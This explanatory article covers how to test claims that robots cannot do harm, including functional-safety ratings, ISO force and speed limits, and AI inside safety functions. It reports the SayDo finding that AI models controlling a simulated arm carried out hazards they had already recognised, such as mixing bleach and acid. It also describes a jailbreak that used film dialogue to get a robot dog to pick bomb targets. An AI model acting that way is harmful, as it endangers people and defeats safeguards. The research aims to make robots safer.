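# Verifying claims that robots cannot do harm

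## What a claim that a robot cannot do harm asserts

Companies that make robots or the AI models inside them sometimes state that a product cannot cause a particular harm, for example that an arm cannot crush a hand or that a delivery robot will never hit a pedestrian. The grounds for these claims vary widely. The motors may be too weak, or a device may cut the power in time. The maker may have a mathematical proof, a long record without accidents, or only confidence in how it trained a neural network. Anyone who has to act on the claim, such as a warehouse buying robots or a regulator approving them for sale, needs to know which of these grounds it rests on.

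For decades this question was easier because an industrial robot repeated a programmed path inside a metal cage. Barez (2026) observes in *AI robots can go rogue* that safety standards assumed anyone who could map the path could bound the risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. A robot that interprets a spoken request and works out its own movements has no path to map in advance. Physical barriers are still used with newer robots. According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, every Digit humanoid the company has deployed works behind them, though it aims to do without them in its fifth generation, Digit 5.

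### From sensors to motors

OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, divides an industrial robot system into a manipulator (the jointed arm), a controller, a handheld device for programming the robot, and an end-effector (the tool at the end of the arm, such as a gripper, welding torch or drill). Newer robots have most of these parts too, and differ mainly in what is inside the controller.

In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure describes the three neural networks that control its robot. The slowest interprets the scene and sets goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. The second, called a learned policy, turns those goals and sensor readings into a target for every joint 200 times a second. The readings come from cameras in the head and palms, touch sensors in the fingertips and position sensors in the joints. The third network, small by current standards at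 10 million parameters, converts the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.

That last network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An inspector checking a safety claim could search the old code for the line that limits how fast a joint turns, and argue about whether the limit was right. Figure trained the network on more than 1,000 hours of human movement in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments, and it contains no such line.

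A carefully built robot also has a separate, much simpler safety circuit alongside this chain. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes it as a loop of three elements: a sensor, a logic unit that decides, and a final element that acts, such as a switch that cuts power to the motors. Agility Robotics added an onboard controller of this sort to step in when the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. NVIDIA sells a robot computer whose safety processor has its own power, clocks and inputs and is physically isolated from the processors that run the AI, so that a crash or a bad command on the AI side leaves the safety circuit working. Google's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) also assumes such a layer, stating that its models need to be connected to safety-critical lower-level controllers, depending on the hardware and the surroundings.

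### Harm, hazard and risk

The running example is a hypothetical 60 kg robot that rolls on wheels, moves boxes around a warehouse with two arms, and runs on a learned policy. Its maker, also hypothetical, sells it in a fleet of 1,000 and describes it as "unable to injure a person".

"Harm" has more than one official definition. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the basic machinery standard known as ISO 12100, limits harm to physical injury and damage to health. If a warehouse robot topples a rack of paint onto an empty floor, that is harm under the guide but not under the machinery standard.

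A hazard is a possible source of harm: the moving arm, the rolling base, a box held at head height. Some hazards are present all the time and others appear suddenly, as when a machine starts up unexpectedly. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, and the likelihood in turn depends on how often people are exposed, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can get out of the way. A fast arm in an aisle nobody enters is a serious hazard and a small risk. (ISO has designers assume, all the same, that a hazard with no protective measure will lead to harm sooner or later.)

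A safety function is an action the machine must perform to keep a risk acceptable, such as stopping the wheels when someone steps in front of them. The description has to be as exact as IEC's example from a pressure plant, in which valve Y opens within 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X reaches 2.6 bar. "Detects people" would be too vague. A safety function usually serves to bring the machine to a safe state, which Schneider Electric, quoting an IEC standard, defines as the state "when safety is achieved". This definition sounds circular, but it makes the designer work out what the state is. For the warehouse robot, standing still with the power off may not be safe if its arms are holding up a box, because the box could fall.

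ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe product may still carry some risk. They regard the popular reading of "safe" as "protected from all hazards" as a misunderstanding, and they advise using a more exact word where possible, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". They also hold that all products carry some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every protective measure has been taken. A maker's claim that a robot cannot do harm therefore conflicts with their position, whatever the robot's design.

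### Categorical, conditional and probabilistic claims

Here are three things the maker could say about the same machine, with invented figures:

- The robot is unable to injure a person.
- On a dry, level floor, carrying no more than 5 kg and with its scanners clean, the robot will stop before it touches an adult who is walking towards it.
- Each robot injures a person no more than once in 800 years of use.

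A claim like the first is categorical, meaning that it rules out the harm under all conditions. No amount of uneventful operation can establish such a claim, though a single injury refutes it. Categorical claims can be sound when they cover only one mechanism. For example, OSHA lists the high-pressure jet from a ruptured hydraulic line among robot hazards, and a robot with no hydraulics cannot injure anyone that way. But "unable to injure a person" covers every mechanism, including those nobody has thought of.

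The second sentence is a conditional claim. A tester can check it by setting up the listed conditions and sending a person or a dummy down the aisle. But an accident on a wet floor would not disprove it. A maker can keep adding conditions until the claim is certainly true but applies to no real warehouse, so a buyer has to ask how often the conditions hold.

The third is probabilistic. It says that the harm happens, but no more often than a stated rate. The figure of 800 years comes from a worked example of IEC's, in which a hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years and a safety function cuts that risk by a factor of 80. At that rate, the owner of one robot could reasonably say "it won't happen here", but the maker is selling 1,000 robots and should expect up to 1.25 injuries a year among them.

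In practice, safety engineering mostly combines the last two. The IEC defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions for a stated period, so it is a rate that applies under specific conditions.

### Five things a checkable claim names

To check a claim, one has to know what harm the claim rules out, the boundary of the system, the operating conditions, the faults and misuse the claim allows for, and the evidence for it. The hypothetical manufacturer has specified only the harm, and only vaguely.

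In a claim that a robot cannot injure anyone, "injure" might mean break a bone or leave a bruise, and the word might cover only blows from the arm. OSHA's list of robot hazards also includes crushing and trapping, parts that fly off, electric shock, and tripping. A robot parked across an aisle can trip someone without moving.

A technically correct claim most easily misleads over what counts as part of the robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second part of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218, avoids the term "collaborative robot" on the ground that only an application can be verified and validated as collaborative. The application includes the workpieces, the task program and the surrounding equipment. ISO contrasts a small harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The same arm could be carrying either. OSHA adds that even robots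 with payloads as low as 3 kg, which look harmless, are used in very dangerous applications. A claim about "the robot" can therefore leave unclear whether it covers the grippers, the boxes or next month's software update. A certificate may not settle this either, because this part of ISO 10218 leaves out the hazards of mobility when someone mounts an arm on a mobile platform. Conformity with it would be evidence about the warehouse robot's arms but not about its driving.

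Under ISO's machinery standard, a designer defines a machine's operating conditions and limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, before identifying any hazards. Agility Robotics asks, "safe for what? For where? And for whom?" Under ISO 10218, the answer to the last question is working adults in a place that excludes or restricts the public. The maker of the warehouse robot has not answered that question, and warehouses have visitors, wet floors and occasionally children.

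A claim that a robot cannot do harm may hold while every part works but not when a scanner fails. Some faults come from wear, but many are systematic, built in by design, specification or programming. IEC reports a British study of 34 control-system incidents, which found that a faulty specification was the primary cause of 44% and that more than 60% of the failures were already in the system when it entered service. People also use robots in ways the maker did not intend. ISO/IEC count this as foreseeable misuse if it follows from readily predictable behaviour, which probably includes a tired worker riding on the robot's base. The predictable users include children, old people and people with disabilities.

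Evidence has to match the claim it supports. Figure writes that its balance network "ensures every motion is executed smoothly, safely, and stably". The main demonstration on the same page is a robot loading and unloading a dishwasher over four minutes and 61 actions, which is good evidence of skill but has almost no bearing on how often such a robot would hurt someone. The quoted phrase is presumably about not falling over. A customer might still read it as a safety claim, though a regulator would not.

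If it filled in all five parts, the invented maker might claim that the robot will not press on an adult's body with more than a stated force when used in aisles closed to the public, with boxes of up to 5 kg and the supplied grippers. The limit would hold even if one component failed or the policy issued the worst command it could, and the evidence would be an outside laboratory's measurements on ten robots. This claim covers only pressing, so dropped boxes and tripping need separate claims.

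### Three meanings of "cannot"

A warehouse robot might go through a month of trials without crushing a hand for any of three reasons, and the trial record would look the same in each case. Its motors may be too weak to crush a hand. They may be strong enough, but a device stopped them each time. Or nothing may have prevented it, and the trained policy never issued the command.

ISO/IEC rank protective measures in a fixed order that separates these cases fairly well. Inherently safe design comes first, because protection built into the machine's own characteristics is likely to keep working. A software bug cannot make a motor exert a crushing force if the motor is too weak to produce one. This holds only if the limit is physical, which is worth checking. Hill Dickinson's *Humanoid robots and the law* (2026) reports that 1X Technologies restricts its robots' ability to handle heavy, sharp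 or hot objects, but that is a physical limit only if the hardware enforces it.

Guards and protective devices come second, because experience shows that even well-designed ones can fail and people can bypass them. They include interlocks, which prevent a hazardous action unless a set condition is met. What an interlock blocks can change from minute to minute. In one NVIDIA design for loading trailers, the system switches off a forklift's onboard safety sensing while the forklift is inside the trailer and cameras detect nobody in the loading area, then restores it when someone walks in. The claim that the forklift cannot hit a worker then depends on the cameras. Software that replaces a physical block deserves particular suspicion, as overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine showed in the 1980s.

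Instructions to the user come last because the user might not follow them. The guide, which dates from 2014, has no rank for training a machine not to do something. By its reasoning, training belongs near the bottom with instructions, because it shapes what the policy tends to do but leaves the machine able to do otherwise. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) likewise argues that safety inside the model creates no boundary between decision and movement that the model cannot bypass. If the model makes an error in a situation unlike its training, nothing outside it stops the arm.

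In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) gave six AI models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes with a hidden danger, such as preparing a buffer solution from two bottles that turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of episodes when asked in chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when they controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had flagged the hazard first, so ignorance was mostly not the cause. One model noted that the mixture would release chlorine gas, poured it, and mentioned the gas in its report afterwards.

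However, the whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. Three closed models showed no measurable increase, and the two from OpenAI stayed at or below 10% throughout, so training can evidently do a lot to prevent harm. Those two also left 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they controlled the arm, though the simulator caused some of those failures. Still, these rates come from eleven tasks with one simulated arm, and even a measured zero would support only a probabilistic claim about similar scenes, not a claim that the robot cannot do harm.

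People can also deliberately get around an AI's training. Barez and colleagues found that AI-controlled robots refused a plain order to hit someone, but when the researchers presented a request as film dialogue, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as good places for a bomb. Barez concludes that safety should not depend on the AI being right at all, and wants a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

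An example from Barez supports the opposing argument. Tilting a kettle is the same movement whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A force limit or a simple stop circuit would not distinguish the two cases, and nearly all of Alt's hazards would get past either safeguard. *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), which Barez co-wrote, therefore calls for layers of protection that take account of context. GRASP Lab's summary, *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), says these layers include written rules for the model, checks at several stages, and training on safety data. Training may be the weakest basis for saying a robot "cannot" do harm, but it may also be most of the available protection against some harms.

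The warehouse robot's maker could well be relying on all three at once: motors too weak to crush a hand, a scanner that stops the wheels, and a policy trained not to leave a box hanging over the edge of a high shelf. If so, "unable" means something different for each hazard, and the falling box is the hazard to ask about first.

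## What functional-safety ratings certify

The scanner that stops the warehouse robot's wheels when someone steps in front of them performs a safety function, which can be officially rated. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, has five performance levels (PL), from a to e. IEC 61508, a standard for safety electronics in any industry, has four safety integrity levels (SIL), and IEC 62061 applies them to machinery. On both scales, a rating depends on the function's estimated average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH) and on whether its maker followed the rules for designing and testing it.

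Most machine builders use ISO 13849-1. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) reports a 2012–2013 survey in which 90% of 715 people used it. Makers still quote both scales because ISO and IEC gave up trying to write a joint standard in October 2015. Hauke and colleagues, who work for Germany's statutory accident insurers, describe the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The current edition, from 2023, keeps the same basic method and bands.

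### Setting the required rating

A designer starts by imagining the machine with no protective measures and lists its hazards in every phase of use, including cleaning and repair. The designer first tries to reduce the risks by redesigning the machine, but in Hauke and colleagues' main example, a guillotine for cutting stacks of paper, the knife can't be made harmless and still cut. The control system has to deal with much of the remaining risk. The guillotine needs six safety functions for this, and the designer sets a required performance level (PL) for each. A PL therefore applies to a single safety function, not the whole machine, and "a PL d robot" could mean that only one function out of ten reached level d.

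The required level depends on three questions about the hazard. In effect, the scale starts at a, and the answers move it up:

- If the injury could be permanent, the level rises by two steps. A 60 kg robot could crush someone against a rack, so this applies.
- If people are often exposed, it rises by one. ISO's threshold is more than once every 15 minutes, or more than a twentieth of the operating time. In a shared aisle this applies too.
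- If people could scarcely get out of the way, it rises by one more. At walking pace they usually could.

That makes d for the function that stops the wheels. A robot too fast to dodge would need e.

A designer may lower the result by one step if a hazardous event is unlikely, for example because similar machines with the same safeguards have few accidents. Hauke and colleagues add that the level must not fall below that of the machines used for comparison, since those machines' low accident rate may be due to their safeguards. A designer may also justify this reduction by arguing that the ordinary control system is reliable. The maker of a robot that runs on a new learned policy would struggle to make either argument, because there are few comparable machines and the policy's reliability is itself in doubt.

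### Redundancy, diagnostics and common causes

Next the designer builds the circuit. ISO 13849-1 sorts circuits into five categories. In categories B and 1, a single fault can disable the function. Category 2 adds automatic tests. A category 3 circuit keeps working after any single fault, usually because it has two channels that can each stop the machine. A category 4 circuit also keeps working when undetected faults accumulate.

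Suppose, for illustration, that one channel of a safety function fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, or 10⁻⁵ per hour, which on its own would be PL a. Now suppose a second, identical channel is added, along with a test at the end of every 8-hour shift that finds any failure. The function is then lost only if both channels fail in the same shift. The chance of that is (8 × 10⁻⁵)², or 6.4 × 10⁻⁹ per shift. This equals 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, over 10,000 times lower than the rate for one channel.

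This assumes that the channels fail independently. Dirt, overheating or a short circuit can disable both at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If only 2% of failures have a common cause, they add 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, 250 times the rate at which both channels fail by coincidence, and the function ends up at PL d. Adding a third identical channel would barely help. ISO 13849-1 addresses this with a scored checklist of eight countermeasures, such as keeping the channels' wiring apart or building them with different technologies. A circuit in categories 2 to 4 must score at least 65 out of 100.

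The example also assumes that the tests detect every dangerous failure. Diagnostic coverage is the share they do detect, and a failure they miss can remain in one channel for years until the other one fails. A category 2 circuit also has to test itself either when someone triggers the safety function or at least 100 times as often as people trigger it.

Hauke and colleagues tell designers to prefer the manufacturer's data sheet over all other sources for the failure rates of individual parts. The usual formulas assume that these rates stay constant over time, and a draft ISO technical report leaves users to check that this holds for their system. PFH is thus calculated from suppliers' figures, not measured by observing the finished function for ten million hours.

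### Adding up the warehouse robot

This table gives the PFH bands, with the SIL that corresponds to each PL. The last column shows how many dangerous failures of one such function to expect each year in the warehouse robot's fleet of 1,000, if each robot runs 4,000 hours a year. (SIL 4 exists, but not for machinery.)

| PL | PFH, per hour | SIL | Failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 40 to 400 |
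| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 12 to 40 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 4 to 12 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.4 to 4 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 0.04 to 0.4 |

To stop the wheels, the robot needs a working scanner, a working safety controller and two working wheel drives. The loss of any one disables the function, so the designer adds their rates. Say that the scanner has a PFH of 3 × 10⁻⁷, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷, and each drive 3 × 10⁻⁷:

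3 × 10⁻⁷ + 1 × 10⁻⁷ + 3 × 10⁻⁷ + 3 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁶

Each of these parts qualifies for PL d, but the function as a whole does not, because PL d requires a PFH below 10⁻⁶. The function is rated PL c, below the required level, so the designer has to revise the circuit. Using drives with a PFH of 1 × 10⁻⁷ each would reduce the total to 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is low enough for PL d.

The result also depends on how the designer defines the function. If "stop" includes the arms, and each arm has seven joints with drives like the original wheel drives, the 14 extra drives add 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the original function drops to PL b. Hauke and colleagues recommend counting only the drives that endanger a person where that person is standing. In one of their examples, opening a guard door stops five drives, but the calculation includes only two. This is reasonable engineering, but a certificate for "stops when a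 person approaches" may cover the wheels and leave out the arms, so a buyer should read the definition of the function before the PL letter.

Once the numbers are good enough, ISO 13849-2 requires validation, a check by analysis and testing that the function meets its specification. For the warehouse robot, this would include driving it at a test dummy while it carries its heaviest load, and probably unplugging a scanner cable to see whether it stops.

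### From a dangerous failure to an injury

The first version of the circuit has a PFH of 10⁻⁶. The fleet runs 4 million hours a year, so the maker should expect about four dangerous failures of the function annually. The owner of a single robot would have one every 250 years on average.

A dangerous failure means the safety function would not work if someone needed it. A person is hurt only if they step in front of the robot before anyone notices the fault, the robot's ordinary controls keep it driving, and they do not move away in time. If people step in front of each robot ten times a day, the first condition will be met within hours. Whether that person is hurt then depends largely on whether the learned policy stops the robot.

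PFH does not measure how often people are injured. The hypothetical claim of at most one injury per robot in 800 years allows the fleet 1.25 injuries a year. With four failures a year, the claim holds only if fewer than about a third of them lead to an injury and nothing else causes any. The maker would need separate evidence for both conditions.

### Faults that the rate leaves out

The calculation covers random part failures but not systematic faults, such as a programming error or a scanner mounted too high to detect someone kneeling. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024), IEC 61508 and related standards require the maker to show that the probability of random failure is low enough and to use prescribed methods for systematic faults.

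Those methods mostly concern the development process. The maker writes a specification, ideally has someone outside the project check it, tests each software module and then the whole, and controls every later change. Higher levels demand stricter measures. Relying on process is sensible because no data sheet gives a failure rate for programming errors, but the resulting rating is easy to misread. PL d means that the hardware should fail less than once in a million hours and that the maker followed the rules for software of that level. The function as a whole could fail more often. Hauke and colleagues write that the best failure figures are worthless if the designer neglected fundamental aspects.

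The British study of 34 control-system incidents gives an idea of what this leaves out. The most common primary cause was a faulty specification. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the other causes as changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation and commissioning (6%). Random hardware failure is not a separate category, though a worn part would presumably count under maintenance. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE, the regulator behind it, reissued it unchanged in *Out of control* (2003) and holds that the findings remain valid. The 20% for later changes is a concern for anyone whose robots receive regular software updates.

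### Certified parts and whole robots

Many claims about certification concern a component. *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* (Begg, 2026) reports on one such product for industrial robots. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025) explains that makers in different industries can reuse components developed under IEC 61508, often after an outside body, such as one of the German TÜVs, has assessed them. Reuse saves a robot maker a great deal of work, because the maker can put the supplier's PFH straight into the sum.

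A sensor's certificate covers the sensor only up to its output. It cannot show whether the robot maker mounted the sensor at the right height, whether the brakes stop a loaded robot in the distance the sensor allows, or whether the sensor is connected to the arms. BSI, the British standards body, quotes a note in the draft of the next edition of IEC 61508 that the standard can apply to part of a safety function but "does not provide a final SIL statement" for that part.

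ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, likewise treats even a complete industrial robot arm as partly completed machinery. Whoever adds a gripper and installs the arm in a workplace to do a task has to meet the requirements in the second part.

### Which standard covers which robot

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 replaced the 2011 edition. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* describes the main change as writing down requirements that engineers previously had to infer. According to IDEC, a maker of safety switches, the additions include a mandatory annex listing the performance that safety functions must reach, so a buyer can compare a manufacturer's ratings with it.

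ISO also divided robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements, and added a test for the maximum force of a Class I arm. Mitsubishi Electric notes that Class I robots are limited in strength and speed, and expects few of them in car factories. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* gives an example of the clearer rules for Class II: when a person programs the robot by hand in reduced-speed mode, a safety function now has to monitor the speed. The new edition also includes most of an earlier specification on robots that share space with people, and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety.

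ISO excludes some robots from ISO 10218, including consumer products, medical robots and service robots that the public can reach. A robot moved from a warehouse to a shop therefore falls under a different standard, even if the robot itself is unchanged.

| Standard | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots and their applications | 2025 editions in force |
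| ISO 13482 | Service robots | In force |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | In force |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots that travel on the ground | Working draft |
| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| ANSI/A3 R15.08 | Industrial mobile robots (US) | Series complete since September 2026 |

The warehouse robot fits awkwardly into this scheme. ISO 10218 covers its arms but not its driving. Its base might count as an industrial truck. If not, it would most naturally fall under ISO's draft *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, which excludes robots that have to balance actively, such as humanoids. A separate project, ISO 25785-1, is meant to cover those. American buyers are better served. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the final part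 of the US series sets out what the company using the robots must do in daily operation.

The common standard, ISO 25874, may not provide a single set of rules. The draft scope in ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* excludes industrial robots under ISO 10218 and service robots under ISO 13482, so the standard would presumably fill gaps between them. The scope also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids, so it would not cover the harm caused by the robot that mixed bleach with hydrochloric acid in Alt's simulation.

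### AI inside a safety function

So far the learned policy has stayed outside the safety function, which consists of a scanner, a simple controller and a switch. A maker may want to replace the scanner with cameras and a neural network that could tell a person from a pallet. The ratings are hard to apply to such a design.

A network can fail even when no hardware has failed. If people step in front of each of the 1,000 robots ten times a day on 250 days a year, there are 2.5 million encounters a year. A network that misses one person in 100,000 would miss 25 a year, compared with about four hardware failures at a PFH of 10⁻⁶, and the PFH would include none of those 25 misses. The process rules also fit networks badly, because they start from a written specification and nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation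 Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the practice of choosing safety measures by SIL can hardly be adapted to machine learning. They propose that makers instead present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its use.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), technical report TR 5469, acknowledges that mature functional-safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it. It offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. It classifies AI in two ways, the first of which is by use. At level A1, the AI can make decisions within the safety function, as the person-detecting network would. At level D, the AI has no influence on the safety function because the designer has separated the two.

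The warehouse robot's policy is probably level C, although it looks like level D. Level C is for AI outside the safety function that can still affect it indirectly. ISO/IEC's example is AI that changes how often the safety system has to act. Suppose a policy update makes the robot pass closer to people, so the scanner has to stop it 100 times a day instead of ten. The safety circuit and its PFH don't change, but a hidden failure now has ten times as many chances a day to hurt someone. A category 2 circuit that relies on frequent tests would also need to be tested ten times as often.

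The other classification is by how well engineers can verify the technology. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. Class II requires additional methods to cover what the standards do not. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A network that recognises people would probably be Class II at best.

These classes will matter more once the new edition of IEC 61508 takes effect. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on part 1 of its successor, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. In the draft that BSI posted, the standard applies on its own to Class I software, but to Class II software only together with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. That provision omits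 Class III, so a maker could not use the standard to claim a SIL for Class III software.

TS 22440 succeeds the 2024 report and has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The examples part was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 11 April 2026. A maker who claims today that its person-detecting network has a SIL should be able to name the document the assessor used.

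A maker that cites a SIL should also be able to say what it applies to. Another note in the draft of IEC 61508 allows a SIL for the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class, including Class III. A maker could therefore truthfully advertise a robot whose neural network runs on a SIL 2 computer, even though nobody has rated the network.

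## Limits on force, speed and energy

A robot too weak to crush a hand needs no safety function to prevent it, so there is no failure rate to calculate. This is the strongest basis a maker can have for saying that a robot "cannot" do this harm. An engineer can check the claim by making the motor push as hard as it can and measuring the force.

Most robots sold for work beside people use power and force limiting, which allows the robot and person to touch but keeps every contact below set limits on force and pressure. According to *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV), such a robot normally needs safety functions that monitor its force, speed and position, rated at performance level d (PL d). Miniature robots are an exception because they are safe by design. The motors of an ordinary force-limited arm could injure someone if those functions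 failed, so its maker can only make a probabilistic claim about safety.

ISO's Class I covers arms that are closer to being physically weak. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, these arms' safety functions usually need only PL b, because they pose no significant hazard even without those functions.

### Limits based on pain

ISO first published the contact limits in 2016, in the technical specification TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO included them unchanged in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed that edition as a harmonised standard on 7 September 2026, so a maker who follows it is now presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

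ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact the person can recoil, as when a robot arm bumps a person's shoulder in open space. In quasi-static contact the robot can trap part of the body against something. The limit for a trapped chest is 140 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 14 kg object, and it doubles to 280 N for a bump. The limits for the head, 65 N on the face and 130 N on the skull, do not double for a bump. Separate pressure limits cover edges and corners, and a contact fails if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit.

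The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz experiment summarised in DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*. The researchers pressed a probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers. They steadily increased the force until it became painful, and a film on the probe recorded the peak pressure. The median volunteer felt pain at 15 N on the chewing muscle and at 58 N on the pad of the index finger, where the middle 80% of results ranged from 35 to 102 N. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds, and age made little difference.

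A robot within these limits can still cause pain. DGUV explains that the pressure limits correspond to the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain before the pressure got that high. On the chewing muscle, the median pain threshold was 66 N/cm² and the limit is 110 N/cm². The limits do seem to be well below what causes injury, since 12,047 measurements produced only 16 small bruises. Under ISO's machinery standard, a painful bump that causes no injury would not count as harm.

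The force limits, including the 140 N for the chest, have a weaker basis. DGUV took them from a review of 180 published sources, aiming to stay below the lowest grade of injury on a standard medical scale. It has since acknowledged that nobody had verified the limits in experiments on people, and it commissioned studies in which over 100 people were struck by a pendulum and slowly pinched. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees will take the results into account in the next revision. The force limits used to certify a robot today may therefore change.

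### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can limit its speed before a collision much more easily than the force during one, so ISO converts the force limit into a speed limit. The calculation treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass m_R and arrives at speed v. The body part has mass m_H and is at rest. The spring represents the flesh and has stiffness k.

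As the flesh compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up until they are moving together. That is when the compression and the force are greatest. By then the two masses have lost kinetic energy of ½μv², where μ is the "reduced mass", given by 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R. The energy has gone into the spring, which holds F²/2k when the force is F. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit:

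v = F / √(μk)

Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the values ISO uses. A chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m. If the warehouse robot drives into someone, all 60 kg of it is moving, so:

μ = (40 × 60) / (40 + 60) = 24 kg

v = 280 / √(24 × 25,000) = 0.36 m/s

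This is about a quarter of walking pace. A lighter robot could go faster: 0.48 m/s at 20 kg and 0.84 m/s at 5 kg. A heavier one loses surprisingly little. At 120 kg the limit is 0.32 m/s, and however heavy the robot gets, the limit never falls below 0.28 m/s, because the extra mass mostly goes into shoving the person away. (For an arm on a fixed base, ISO uses half the mass of the moving parts plus the load.)

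Using the chest gives a lenient limit, though. The table applies the same formula to other body parts the 60 kg robot might hit.

| Body part | Limit if free to recoil | Top speed | Limit if trapped | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 0.36 m/s | 140 N | 0.11 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 1.3 m/s | 140 N | 0.07 m/s |
| Lower leg | 260 N | 0.18 m/s | 130 N | 0.07 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 0.12 m/s | 65 N | 0.03 m/s |

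A rolling base will usually hit a shin first, which halves the permitted speed. ISO assigns the lower leg an effective mass of 75 kg, the mass of a whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg away.

The speeds for trapped body parts follow a correction by Zanella and colleagues. ISO lowers the force limit for trapping but leaves the person's mass in the formula, as if they could still recoil. For the chest, that would allow 0.18 m/s. A chest against a rack cannot move, so the flesh must absorb all of the robot's energy, and the limit drops to 0.11 m/s. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's method may underestimate the risk of trapping. The formula also leaves out the motors, which may keep pushing after the impact, so a robot within the speed limit can still crush someone if nothing limits its force.

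Because v is the robot's speed relative to the person, someone who walks into the parked robot at 1.4 m/s exceeds the chest limit nearly four times over. A careful maker would restrict the claim to the robot's own motion.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compares this simple formula with collision measurements on two robot arms. For a brief contact at one position of a UR10e, the formula gave a limit of 0.26 m/s, and the measured safe speeds ranged from 0.25 to 0.5 m/s, depending on the arm's covering and how it stopped. For a longer contact with a KUKA iiwa, the formula gave a limit of 0.16 m/s, and the measured safe speeds were 0.25 m/s or more. The formula was cautious or nearly right in these cases, but a designer could not have known which in advance.

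DGUV has installers measure force and pressure with a sensor on a spring as stiff as the relevant body part. They have to switch off any limit on force or speed that is not a safety function, or else assume the worst case. Even if a robot's learned policy tends to slow it down near people, the installer cannot rely on this and has to test at the highest speed the safety functions allow. Changing the program can also require new measurements.

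### Hazards outside the limits

In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asks whether a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it handles a knife. Limiting the arm's force cannot make a knife or a pan of hot oil safe. Even an ordinary box lowers the warehouse robot's allowed speed from 0.36 to 0.15 m/s. The pressure limit for a bump on the breastbone is 240 N/cm², so a corner that touches half a square centimetre may press with only 120 N.

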